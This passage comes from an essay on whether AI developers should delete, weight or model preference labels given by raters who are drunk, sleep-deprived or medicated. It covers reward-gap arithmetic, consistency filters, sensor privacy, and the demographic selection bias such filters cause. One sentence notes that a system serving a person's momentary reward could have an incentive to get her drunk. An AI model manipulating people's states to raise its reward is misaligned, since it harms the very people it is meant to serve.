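Any fixed limit will separate people who are nearly identical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sober raters miss a dangerous dose 5% of the time, and that the rate rises by one percentage point for every 0.01% of BAC. A rater at 0.079% misses it 12.9% of the time and a rater at 0.080% misses it 13.0% of the time. A rule with a threshold of 0.08% keeps the first rater's answers and deletes the second's. (Giving the answers less weight as BAC rises would avoid this jump.)

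This does not make every threshold equally good. Suppose each answer is worth 1 to the company, and each missed dose costs it 8. If *p* is the chance of a miss, the net value of an answer is 1 − 8*p*:

| BAC | Chance of a miss | Net value of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.60 |
| 0.07% | 12% | 0.04 |
| 0.08% | 13% | −0.04 |
| 0.15% | 20% | −0.60 |

The company breaks even at 0.075%. Moving the limit to 0.07% or 0.08% hardly matters, because answers near the break-even point do about as much good as harm. Moving it to 0.15% would let in many answers that do more harm than good. If the harm from a missed dose were 10 instead of 8, the best limit would fall to 0.05%.

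People accept cut-offs of this kind in other areas. Judgement develops gradually, but a country may still set its voting age at 18 because, as with a drink-driving limit, it needs a line that everyone can know in advance. A developer can defend a threshold by choosing it before looking at the answers, applying it to everyone, and checking that a slightly different threshold would produce much the same learned rewards.

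But this defence assumes that more is steadily worse, which is plausible for alcohol and missed doses. Caffeine does not follow this pattern. Pitsikas and colleagues note that moderate doses of 100 to 300 mg generally improve alertness and reaction times, while doses above 400 mg can have bad effects, and daily users also slow down without it. Graham would need a lower limit as well as an upper one, while someone who never drinks coffee would need no lower limit, so no single number could work for both.

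## Deleting, weighting or modelling the marked episodes

After choosing a threshold, a developer still has to decide what to do with the answers above it. The simplest choice is to delete them, and Ana's hundred answers show how this affects the learned reward.

### What deletion does to the reward gap

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two options is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. If Ana picks A with probability p, then:

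r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Ana picks A in 62 of her 100 answers, so the full set gives a gap of ln(62/38), or about 0.49. Deleting the 20 answers she gave at 0.08% leaves 56 choices of A and 24 of B, which raises the gap to ln(56/24), or about 0.85.

Both figures describe the data correctly. The gap of 0.49 describes Ana's judgement over the whole period, including the fifth of her answers she gave drunk, and the gap of 0.85 describes her judgement when sober. If she goes on drinking as often as before, 0.49 will better predict how many times she picks A in a year. It predicts individual evenings badly, because it implies a 62% chance of picking A every time, whereas she picks A 70% of the time when sober and 30% when drunk. A developer who calls 0.85 the "corrected" figure has already decided that Ana's sober judgement is the one to report.

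Deletion also makes the estimate less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 with all 100 answers and from about 0.4 to 1.3 with 80, which is nearly a fifth wider.

A machine that picked the option with the higher reward would suggest staying at home in both cases. The drunk answers would reverse this only if they made up more than half of the total. But the size of the gap matters when the machine has to weigh it against something else. Suppose going out would also let Ana do a favour for a friend, worth 0.6 on the same scale. A machine that learned from all her answers would suggest going out, because 0.6 is more than the gap of 0.49, while one that learned only from her sober answers would still suggest staying at home.

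Deletion can do more damage when people answer some kinds of question only in the marked state. If Ana had been drunk every time she chose music for a party, deleting those episodes would mean the machine had to estimate her taste in party music from what she plays at home.

### When the effects of a state cancel out

In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, rewards depend on the rater's state. If a developer deletes nothing, standard training fits a single reward gap to the average of the choice probabilities over all the states in the data.

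The effects of people's states average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but this condition is stricter than it sounds, because effects that cancel in the rewards may not cancel in the choices. Suppose a rater's reward for A is usually 1 higher than her reward for B, and her mood adds 2 to this gap on half of all days and subtracts 2 on the others. She picks A 95% of the time on the first kind of day and 27% on the second, which averages 61%. A machine that fits this average learns a gap of only 0.45, so it still ranks A above B but underestimates her preference by more than half.

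A shift in one direction does not average out, and later training can amplify it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which two answers are equally good, but rater states raise the share of people who pick one of them from 50% to 53%, creating a reward gap of about 0.12. Training a language model on these rewards then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, a model that used to give the two answers equally often will give the favoured one about 77% of the time. This assumes ideal training, and a real model may move less.

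Raters who work under the same conditions may also shift together. Using invented but plausible numbers, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 could provide only as much evidence as 48 independent raters. This dependence would not make the shift larger, but would make it harder to measure accurately.

Developers usually test a reward model on answers they held back from training. This will not reveal the problem if the answers come from the same raters in the same mix of states. Suppose a developer tests the two versions of Ana's reward gap on new answers, a fifth of them drunk. Both versions always predict A, so both are right 62% of the time. A score based on the predicted probabilities will favour the version trained on everything, because its 62% matches the test data and the other version's 70% does not. On a test made up only of sober answers, the same score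 will favour the version trained on sober answers, because the result depends on who supplied the test answers and what state they were in.

All of this is still a hypothesis that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested on a real system. Their planned pilot study would check whether they can reliably measure certain features of a model's answers, such as how quickly it validates a distressed user's feelings, but not whether the raters' states caused those features. They say the hypothesis would become less likely if the pattern of labels stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions.

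### What a consistency check would miss

A developer could exclude raters for contradicting themselves rather than for their physiological readings. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined people's ratings of AI answers and potentially harmful requests. One person scored the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the AI greeted them, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, scoring one at 100 for harmfulness and the other at 0.

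To test whether this matters, the researchers used harm ratings from about 100 people. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of that person's scores. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

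The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that averaged 13 points higher than the other half's, on a scale of 0 to 100. Deleting the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that amount, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13 points as the shift that filtering causes.

These results show that the choice of filter can change what a machine learns about harm, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. The consistent raters may just be stricter. The measure could also penalise careful raters, since someone who distinguishes mild from severe requests within a theme will give more varied scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

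A consistency filter would not detect that alcohol reverses Ana's preference. Suppose a developer asks her each question twice in the same session, and her two answers are independent. When she is sober, the probability that they match is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. When she is drunk, it is 0.3² + 0.7², which is also 58%. The filter would likewise miss the drinkers and sleepy students who passed GARP.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking paid raters for self-consistency and model a careless answer as a coin toss. This model fits a rater who has stopped reading, whose two answers would agree only 50% of the time, but not one who reads carefully and wants something different. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect people who consistently interpret a word like "helpful" in their own way.

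Breath readings could reveal Ana's shift by letting the developer identify which answers she gave sober and which she gave drunk. Her sober and drunk answers to the same question would agree only 42% of the time, compared with 58% for two answers given in the same state. Without the readings, the developer could not tell these two kinds of pairs apart.

### Four ways to use a reading

A developer can delete, weight or model the marked episodes, or ignore the readings altogether. Each choice depends on a different assumption about whose judgement counts.

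| Option | What the machine learns about Ana | Normative assumption | Cost in data | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | A leads by 0.49 | Each state counts in proportion to how often she answers in it | None | None |
| Delete | A leads by 0.85 | Only sober answers count | 20 answers | A reading for every session |
| Give drunk answers half weight | A leads by 0.64 | A drunk answer deserves half a vote | Part of the evidence in 20 answers | A reading, and a stored weight that hints at it |
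| Learn a reward for each state | A leads by 0.85 sober, B by 0.85 drunk | None yet, but someone must choose when the machine acts | Many answers needed in every state | Stored readings, and perhaps new ones whenever the machine acts |
| Ask again when sober | A leads by about 0.85, if new answers replace old ones | The later answer is the better one | 20 extra questions | A reading, kept until she answers again |

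**Weighting.** Training normally adds up a penalty for each answer the model predicts badly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each penalty by a weight, w, that reflects how much the developer trusts the answer. If Ana's drunk answers have weight w, her share of choices for A becomes (56 + 6w) / (80 + 20w). Setting w to 0 has the same effect as deleting her drunk answers, while setting it to 1 counts them in full.

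If alcohol only made Ana careless, an experiment could help set the weight. For example, if alcohol halved her β, each answer would carry about a quarter as much information about a small reward gap. But alcohol reversed her choices, and no experiment can show whether her drunk answers should count half as much as her sober ones or a third as much. Weighting by consistency doesn't help either, because her drunk answers are as consistent as her sober ones.

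**Learning a reward for each state** keeps all the data, and the developer can still decide later to use only the sober reward. But the marked state usually supplies few answers. With 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for Ana's drunk reward gap runs from −1.8 to 0.1, so the developer could not quite rule out that she is indifferent. They could get more from the data by assuming that alcohol shifts her answers to all questions by the same amount, but it may make her keener on dancing without changing her view of tax advice.

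The developer also has to say which reward the machine should serve. If it serves whichever reward Ana has at the moment, it may have an incentive to get her drunk. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this danger.

Researchers already model changes in people's performance to decide whether a person or a machine should handle the next case. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that an expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as cases accumulate. Their system gives more cases to the machine as the expert tires. The experts are simulated, and the system calculates their fatigue from the number of cases they have handled.

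Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, instead track whether the expert's recent answers were right. They mention that a system could use bodily measurements to describe the expert's state, but their experiments also use simulated experts and no such measurements. They do give evidence that real people drift. In a study they cite, 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Some drops of this size could be due to chance.

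Both systems improve by comparing people's answers with correct answers, which exist for mammograms but not for Ana's evenings. A developer could use these methods to model how often drunk raters miss a dangerous dose, but not to find out which of Ana's two reward gaps is right.

**Asking again.** The developer can use the reading only to choose which questions to repeat when Ana is sober. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving at least 20 other items between a question and its repetition, preferably in a different session, so that people do not answer from memory. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

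The developer should also repeat some questions that Ana first answered sober, because she changes her answer 42% of the time even when she is sober on both occasions. If she answered 20 questions drunk and again sober, about 12 answers would change, but about 8 would have changed if she had been sober both times. The delay between answers might matter as well. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, annotators who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. When they labelled it more than a day apart, the score was 0.65. That study compared different people, and the long delays came mostly in a busy part of the university term, so it does not show that time alone changes anyone's mind.

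If the sober answer automatically replaces the drunk one, asking again rests on the same normative assumption as deletion, but loses no data. It is better to look at why the answer changed. If Ana says that she missed the dose, the developer can discard her first answer. If she understood both times, the developer can keep both and record that they conflict. Asking again is therefore the most informative option for learning about one person. For a company with a million labels about tax and medicine, deletion is cheaper and probably good enough.

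### What monitoring reveals

No system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to delete or weight preference labels according to a rater's measured bodily state. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* chooses annotators by mood and fatigue, but it uses simulated annotators and takes no measurements from real people.

Researchers mostly record raters' bodily signals to learn more about what the raters prefer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams and mouse tracking to record where 59 paid, consenting raters looked and pointed about ten times a second. With these data, a model's accuracy in predicting which of two answers a rater preferred rose from 55% to 64%. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they judged AI answers, and found that people read the answers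 they preferred differently from the others.

Data like these could show more directly than a breath test whether a rater understood an answer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to follow what raters read, and found that they often skip the later parts of answers. A developer could check whether Ana looked at the line with the dangerous dose, whatever her blood alcohol level. But the developer would have a continuous record of what she looked at, and would lose some raters whose cameras or reading habits did not suit the system. Chang and colleagues started with 83 workers and removed 24 after checking their gaze data and written summaries.

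*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) uses electrical signals from the scalp to estimate how hard people are thinking and whether they agree with an AI as they talk to it. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) explores using blood flow in the brain as feedback for training machines. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) trains robots with the signals a person's brain produces on noticing an error. It presents these signals as useful because they are involuntary, so the person doesn't have to stop to give feedback. This is a drawback for privacy, because Ana can't choose not to notice a mistake the way she can choose not to click on an answer.

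Even simple devices collect far more data than an exclusion rule needs, which is one yes or no per episode. The research wristband in *Beyond Productivity* (2026), a study of software developers at work, records pulse and movement in three directions 64 times a second, skin conductance four times a second and skin temperature once a second. That is about 940,000 numbers an hour. A better design would make the comparison on the device and send only the result to the developer of the learning system.

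A list of results can still be revealing. If Viktor is above 0.08% on 340 evenings in a year, anyone who sees the list can tell that he drinks heavily, and gaps where the developer deleted his sessions would suggest the same. Tests for other markers could show that a rater takes an antidepressant or is pregnant. A developer who deletes marked answers can destroy the readings afterwards, but one who learns a reward for each state has to keep the readings with the answers.

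Paid raters may also find it hard to refuse to wear a sensor, because those who decline may get no work. European data protection law usually requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground for using health data, and regulators doubt that workers can freely consent to an employer's request. If a company pays only for the answers it keeps, raters who have slept badly have a reason to cheat the sensor.

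Developers could avoid sensors by looking for fatigue in records they already have, such as the time of each answer, but these records may not be enough to detect it. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, agreement between annotators fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last, but their speed did not predict whether they agreed. A developer who wants to know whether a rater is tired or drunk may have to ask, and some raters will not tell the truth.

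## Whose answers the filter removes

Even with accurate sensors and honest raters, an exclusion rule can change whose views a machine learns. Some groups are intoxicated more often than others, so applying the same threshold to everyone removes more of their answers. This is selection bias, in which the people whose answers remain differ systematically from the full group of raters.

Suppose a company asks people whether they prefer a detailed chatbot answer or a brief one, then drops the responses of anyone who slept too little the night before.

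| | Day workers | Night workers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Support for A | 55% | 25% | 49% |
| Answers the filter drops | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Share of remaining answers | 88% | 12% | 100% |
| Support for A afterwards | 55% | 25% | 51% |

The filter has turned a narrow majority for brief answers into a narrow majority for detailed ones, although nobody has changed their mind. The night workers' share has fallen by 7.8 percentage points, and their support for A is 30 points lower than the day workers', so overall support for A rises by 0.078 × 30, or about 2.3 points. If both groups supported A equally, or if the filter removed the same proportion of each, support would stay at 49%.

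The damage a filter can do also depends on how many answers it removes. Removing 2% of the answers can't move support for A outside the range of 48% to 50%, no matter whose answers they are, while removing 18% could in principle move it anywhere between 38% and 60%.

### Short sleep

In 2024, 30.5% of American adults averaged less than seven hours of sleep, according to *Short Sleep Duration and Sleep Difficulties Among Adults* (2026), by the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). The share was nearly the same for men and women but differed among other groups. The table below gives the report's figures by race. The figures by occupation come from Shockey's *Short Sleep Duration by Occupation Group* (2017), those for single parents from NCHS's *Sleep Duration, Quality of Sleep, and Use of Sleep Medication*, and those for shift workers from *Shift Work and Sleep*, by the US Centers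 for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Group | Usually sleep less than seven hours |
|---|---|
| Asian adults | 27.9% |
| White adults | 28.9% |
| Hispanic adults | 29.0% |
| Black adults | 40.2% |
| Factory and other production workers | 42.9% |
| Rail workers | 52.7% |
| Single fathers | 37.5% |
| Single mothers | 43.5% |
| Daytime workers | 35.9% |
| Night-shift workers | 61.8% |

All the figures except those by race are at least ten years old. They also describe people's usual sleep, while an exclusion rule would check the night before each session, so someone who averages six and a half hours would sometimes pass. As a rough guide, if 12% of raters were Black, a seven-hour threshold would reduce that share to about 10%.

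The invented example is fairly realistic. If the filter removed 35.9% of the day workers' answers and 61.8% of the night workers', support for A would again rise to 51%.

A lower threshold would distort the results less. Santonja, Dros and colleagues (2026), in *Shift work schedule patterns and sleep outcomes*, surveyed workers in eight European countries and found that 6.2% of permanent day workers and 16.2% of permanent night workers averaged less than six hours of sleep. A six-hour threshold would keep most people in both groups, and at these rates support for A would rise by only half a point.

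Night work is more common in some groups than in others. *Prevalence of Overnight Work* (Wong, Alterman and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2015 survey of American workers to estimate how many had worked at any time between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. in the past month. About 17% of Black workers had, compared with 14.5% of white and 11.6% of Hispanic workers. The rate was also higher among workers whose education ended with high school (16.7%) than among university graduates (11.6%). About half of the overnight workers usually slept less than seven hours. A sleep filter could therefore change the racial and educational mix of a dataset even if the developer recorded neither race nor education.

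New parents are an extreme case. In *Device-measured postpartum sleep and breastfeeding contexts among women in urban Vietnam*, only 22 of 197 mothers slept seven hours or more, so a seven-hour threshold would remove 89% of the group. Short sleep can also continue for years. *Persistent Short Sleep Duration From Pregnancy* followed 3,922 Americans who had given birth, and found that about 26% reported short sleep during pregnancy and 38% about three years after the birth.

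Broken sleep can also be a problem, even when people sleep for enough hours. Parents of infants in *Sleep and light ecologies of parents with young infants* slept for about eight and a half hours on average, but woke two or three times a night and lay awake for about 40 minutes. A threshold based on total hours would classify many of them as rested, although some rarely got more than four hours of unbroken sleep.

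### Medication, alcohol and hormones

A sleep filter removes some of a person's sessions, but an antidepressant filter removes all of them for as long as treatment lasts. *Trends in Prescription Medication Use for Depression Symptoms* reports that 15.3% of American women and 7.3% of men took medication for depression in 2023. From 2015 to 2018, according to NCHS's *Antidepressant Use Among Adults*, 24.3% of women aged 60 or over had taken an antidepressant in the past month, compared with 5.5% of men under 40. At these rates, the filter would exclude the older women more than four times as often as the younger men.

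A blood test would also remove a larger share of rural people than of city people, partly because city people are more likely to receive counselling or therapy, which it can't detect. NCHS's *Mental Health Treatment Among Adults* (2026) reports that 22.9% of adults outside metropolitan areas took some kind of medication for their mental health in 2024, compared with 16.7% in the centres of large cities. Counselling and therapy were less common outside metropolitan areas, at 10.6% compared with 15.2%.

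Alcohol use varies much more between countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 2.9% of people in its Eastern Mediterranean Region, which runs from Morocco to Pakistan, had drunk alcohol in the past year. In its European Region, two-thirds of adults drink, and men drink nearly four times as much as women, according to Global Issues' *Europe tops the charts for alcohol consumption* (2024). Worldwide, 56% of people aged 15 or over did not drink in 2019, according to WHO figures quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Prevalence and Per Capita Consumption of Alcohol Use Worldwide*.

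In the United States, 54% of adults say they drink, according to Gallup's *Americans' Drinking Remains at Record Low* (2026). Figures in the Jerusalem Post's report on Gallup's 2025 survey imply rates of about 57% for men and 51% for women, down from 62% for both in 2023. Age makes a larger difference among the young, partly because the legal drinking age is 21. *Trends in Substance Use among Young Adults* (2025), by the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), reports that 27.2% of people aged 18 to 20 had drunk alcohol in the past month, compared with 58.9% of those aged 21 to 25.

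These figures show whom an alcohol filter could affect, but most drinkers are sober most of the time. The American drinkers in Gallup's survey averaged 3.2 drinks in the past week. A filter with a 0.08% threshold would probably remove very few answers from paid raters who work during the day, so it would hardly change the result. It could matter more for chatbot users late on a Saturday night. Women drink less than men on average, but they also reach a given BAC after fewer drinks, so the filter might not remove many more men than women. *Binge Alcohol Use in the Past Month* (SAMHSA, 2025) allows for a similar difference by defining binge drinking as four or more drinks on one occasion for women and five or more for men.

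The choice of hormonal marker can determine in advance which groups the filter affects. A rule that excluded people around ovulation would never exclude men, pregnant women or women past menopause. It would also miss most women on the combined contraceptive pill, which usually prevents ovulation. A rule against high progesterone would exclude pregnant women for months. Total cortisol is two to three times its usual level in late pregnancy, and oestrogen in contraceptive pills also raises it, so a "stress" threshold based on total cortisol could exclude many women who felt calm.

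### When the device makes more mistakes about some people

A filter can also remove more answers from one group than from another when both are intoxicated equally often. Suppose two groups each give 1,000 answers, 100 of them while drunk, and a sensor correctly flags 90 of those 100 in each group. If the sensor also wrongly flags 5% of sober answers in the first group and 20% in the second, the filter deletes 135 answers from the first group and twice as many, 270, from the second.

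Optical sensors are a concern because they shine light into the skin and measure how much returns, and melanin absorbs some of it. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared blood tests with readings from pulse oximeters, which use light to estimate blood oxygen. Among patients whose oximeter readings looked acceptable, the blood test showed dangerously low oxygen in about 12% of Black patients and 4% of white patients.

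Other optical devices may not have the same fault. Also in 2020, Brinnae Bent and colleagues tested the heart-rate sensors in several wearables on 53 people and found no significant difference in accuracy between skin tones. Errors were about 30% larger during activity than at rest, so a filter based on heart rate might make more mistakes about a courier who answers questions between deliveries than about someone at a desk.

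A breathalyser needs a minimum volume of air, which some people with severe lung disease can't supply. If the system treats an incomplete test as a positive one, it removes these people's answers because of their disease. Someone with small lungs may also have to breathe out a larger fraction of the air in their lungs to reach the minimum, and the physiologist Michael Hlastala has argued that this raises the reading.

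Inherited differences in how people process alcohol could also cause errors. Hundreds of millions of people, mostly of East Asian descent, have a variant of the gene ALDH2 that slows the removal of acetaldehyde, a toxic substance the body makes from alcohol. After one drink, they may flush, feel sick and have a racing heart. A breath test can still measure their alcohol correctly, but a wearable that infers impairment from heart rate and skin temperature, as Kaczor and colleagues' system does, could classify them as drunk because of these reactions unless its training data included enough people with the variant.

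### Who agrees to be measured

Some answers are lost before anyone applies the filter, because some raters refuse to wear a sensor or take a breath test. A rater who drinks has more reason to refuse a breath test than one who never does, and a rater in early pregnancy may not want a sensor to reveal it to a client.

Participation can differ strongly even in ordinary surveys that use no sensor. Santonja and colleagues could analyse only 6,245 of their 13,469 eligible respondents, mainly because others left out important information. They warn that dropping out may be related to education, income and workload. People who struggled with shift work could also have been more willing to finish. *Gender Inequality in Managing Childhood Sleep* studied only mothers because only 2% of fathers completed the questionnaires.

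In the invented example, suppose every day worker accepts the sensor but half of the night workers refuse. If the filter removes the same proportions as before, night workers supply 6.5% of the remaining answers, and support for A reaches 53%. A company that counted deletions only among people who wore the sensor would miss a large part of this change.

### What happens when surveys remove inattentive people

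No published study appears to have compared the make-up of a preference dataset before and after removing answers from people with physiological signs of intoxication. The closest evidence comes from surveys that remove people who fail an attention check, such as an item that tells them to select "Agree Strongly". This is only an analogy, since sober people can fail such a check and drunk people can pass it, but both methods discard answers because of a sign that the people giving them were not at their best.

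Removing inattentive respondents excludes some groups more than others. Berinsky and colleagues (2014) found that young, Black, male and less educated respondents were more likely to fail attention checks. Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention varied with age, gender, education, the device people used and how many surveys they had taken before. They conclude that removing inattentive people is likely to leave a biased sample, and recommend shortening questions so that people of different backgrounds and abilities can read them carefully.

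The choice of attention check also matters. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Berinsky and colleagues gave the same people four checks. Passing one was only modestly related to passing another. Some careful people misread the instructions and some careless ones guessed correctly, so the people who pass may not be typical of those who are paying attention.

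Removing many people does not always change the result. About 39% of the respondents to an international survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) failed a demanding attention check. The 8,631 who passed had substantially the same preferences about AI regulation as the full sample and, if anything, slightly stronger ones. This is consistent with inattention mostly adding noise.

The comparison is less sensitive than it looks, because the people who passed also made up 61% of the full sample. If they had differed from the others by 10 percentage points on some question, removing the others would have moved the result by only 3.9 points. Still, it is good evidence that a filter can greatly change who remains without greatly changing the average answer. By contrast, Ghafouri and colleagues' consistency filter reversed many majority verdicts on whether a request was harmful.

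The filter is most worrying when people's answers are connected with the state it detects. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* explains that excluding inattentive people can bias even a randomised experiment if the outcome affects their attention. A sleep filter could similarly bias the results if a hospital asked nurses how many night shifts in a row a scheduling program should be allowed to assign. Nurses willing to work many nights are more likely to be short of sleep, so the filter would remove more of their answers. It would also remove many answers from nurses exhausted by the present schedule who want it changed.

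### Repairing the sample

Survey researchers often correct for missing people by reweighting, which means counting some of the remaining answers more heavily. In the invented example, the filter keeps 90% of the day workers' answers and 50% of the night workers'. If each remaining day-worker answer counts 1/0.9 times and each remaining night-worker answer counts twice, the groups' shares return to 80% and 20%, and support for A returns to 49%.

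Reweighting works only if the remaining answers resemble the deleted ones. Suppose night workers choose detailed answers 40% of the time when rested and 10% when short of sleep, which still averages 25%. The filter keeps the rested answers, and reweighting gives 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 40%, or 52%. This is a poor estimate of what people chose, but if lack of sleep caused the difference, it is a good estimate of what they would have chosen when rested. The company has to decide which of the two it wants to estimate.

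Reweighting also becomes unreliable when few people remain. Suppose each of the 197 Vietnamese mothers had answered one yes-or-no question, and a seven-hour filter left 22 answers. Each remaining answer would have to count about nine times. If opinion was evenly divided, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points, compared with 7 for the full group. If the filter removes everyone in a group, as a test for antidepressants does with people who take them every day, no answers are left to reweight. The developer could use answers from similar people who don't take antidepressants, but would have to assume that the two groups want the same things.

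Reweighting also requires the developer to know which raters belong to the affected group. *Antidepressant Prescribing Trends for Adults With and Without Autism* reports that doctors in the United Kingdom prescribed antidepressants to 30.0% of autistic adults in 2023 and 14.7% of other adults. An antidepressant filter would therefore remove autistic people about twice as often. But few companies know which of their raters are autistic, and many raters would reasonably object to being asked.

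A threshold relative to each person avoids some of these difficulties. If the company drops the 10% of each person's sessions that followed their shortest nights, both groups lose the same proportion of answers and the night workers keep their 20% share. But the rule would keep the answers of a nurse who slept her usual five hours and delete those of an accountant who slept six and a half hours instead of his usual eight. As with Viktor's usual evenings, a relative threshold suits questions about taste better than checks on medical doses.

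Repeating the questions on a day off would show whether the night workers answer differently when rested, but some people have no rested day on which to repeat them. A single mother with a newborn may not have one for months.

Whatever the company does, it can publish how many answers it removed from each group. Survey researchers do this less often than they should. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) reports that few datasets are suitable for studying inattention because most published work releases only "cleaned" data, without the people who failed.

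Publishing removal rates allows other people to work out how wrong the result could be. If the filter removes half of the night workers' answers and 25% of the rest favour A, support among all night workers could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%. Reporting that wide range is more honest than reporting 25% alone. The company should combine very small groups before publishing, since a removal rate for the only two pregnant raters would reveal something about both.

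### When keeping the answers misrepresents people

A defender of the filter can reply that keeping the night workers' tired answers may misrepresent them too. If they choose brief answers at 4 a.m. because they can't concentrate, a machine that learns from those choices will treat a preference caused by exhaustion as one of their values. It might then give them brief answers when they are on holiday and would like the details, or leave out something they need to know about a medicine.

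The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people who have long lived in poverty may adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their modest wishes are a poor measure of how well they are doing. An exhausted parent who asks only for an easier evening may also want much more from life, and a machine would be seriously mistaken to treat that request as a complete account of the parent's values.

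But the brief answers could also suit the night workers' lives. Someone with a five-minute break may want a short answer however well they slept. If the company deletes these choices and trains a single model for everyone, the day workers' preference for detail will have more influence on the answers night workers get.

The reply is therefore a good reason to look for rested answers from the same people, but a weaker reason to delete their tired answers when no rested ones exist. If the question is how someone wants to be helped during a night shift, the tired answers may be the most relevant ones the company has.
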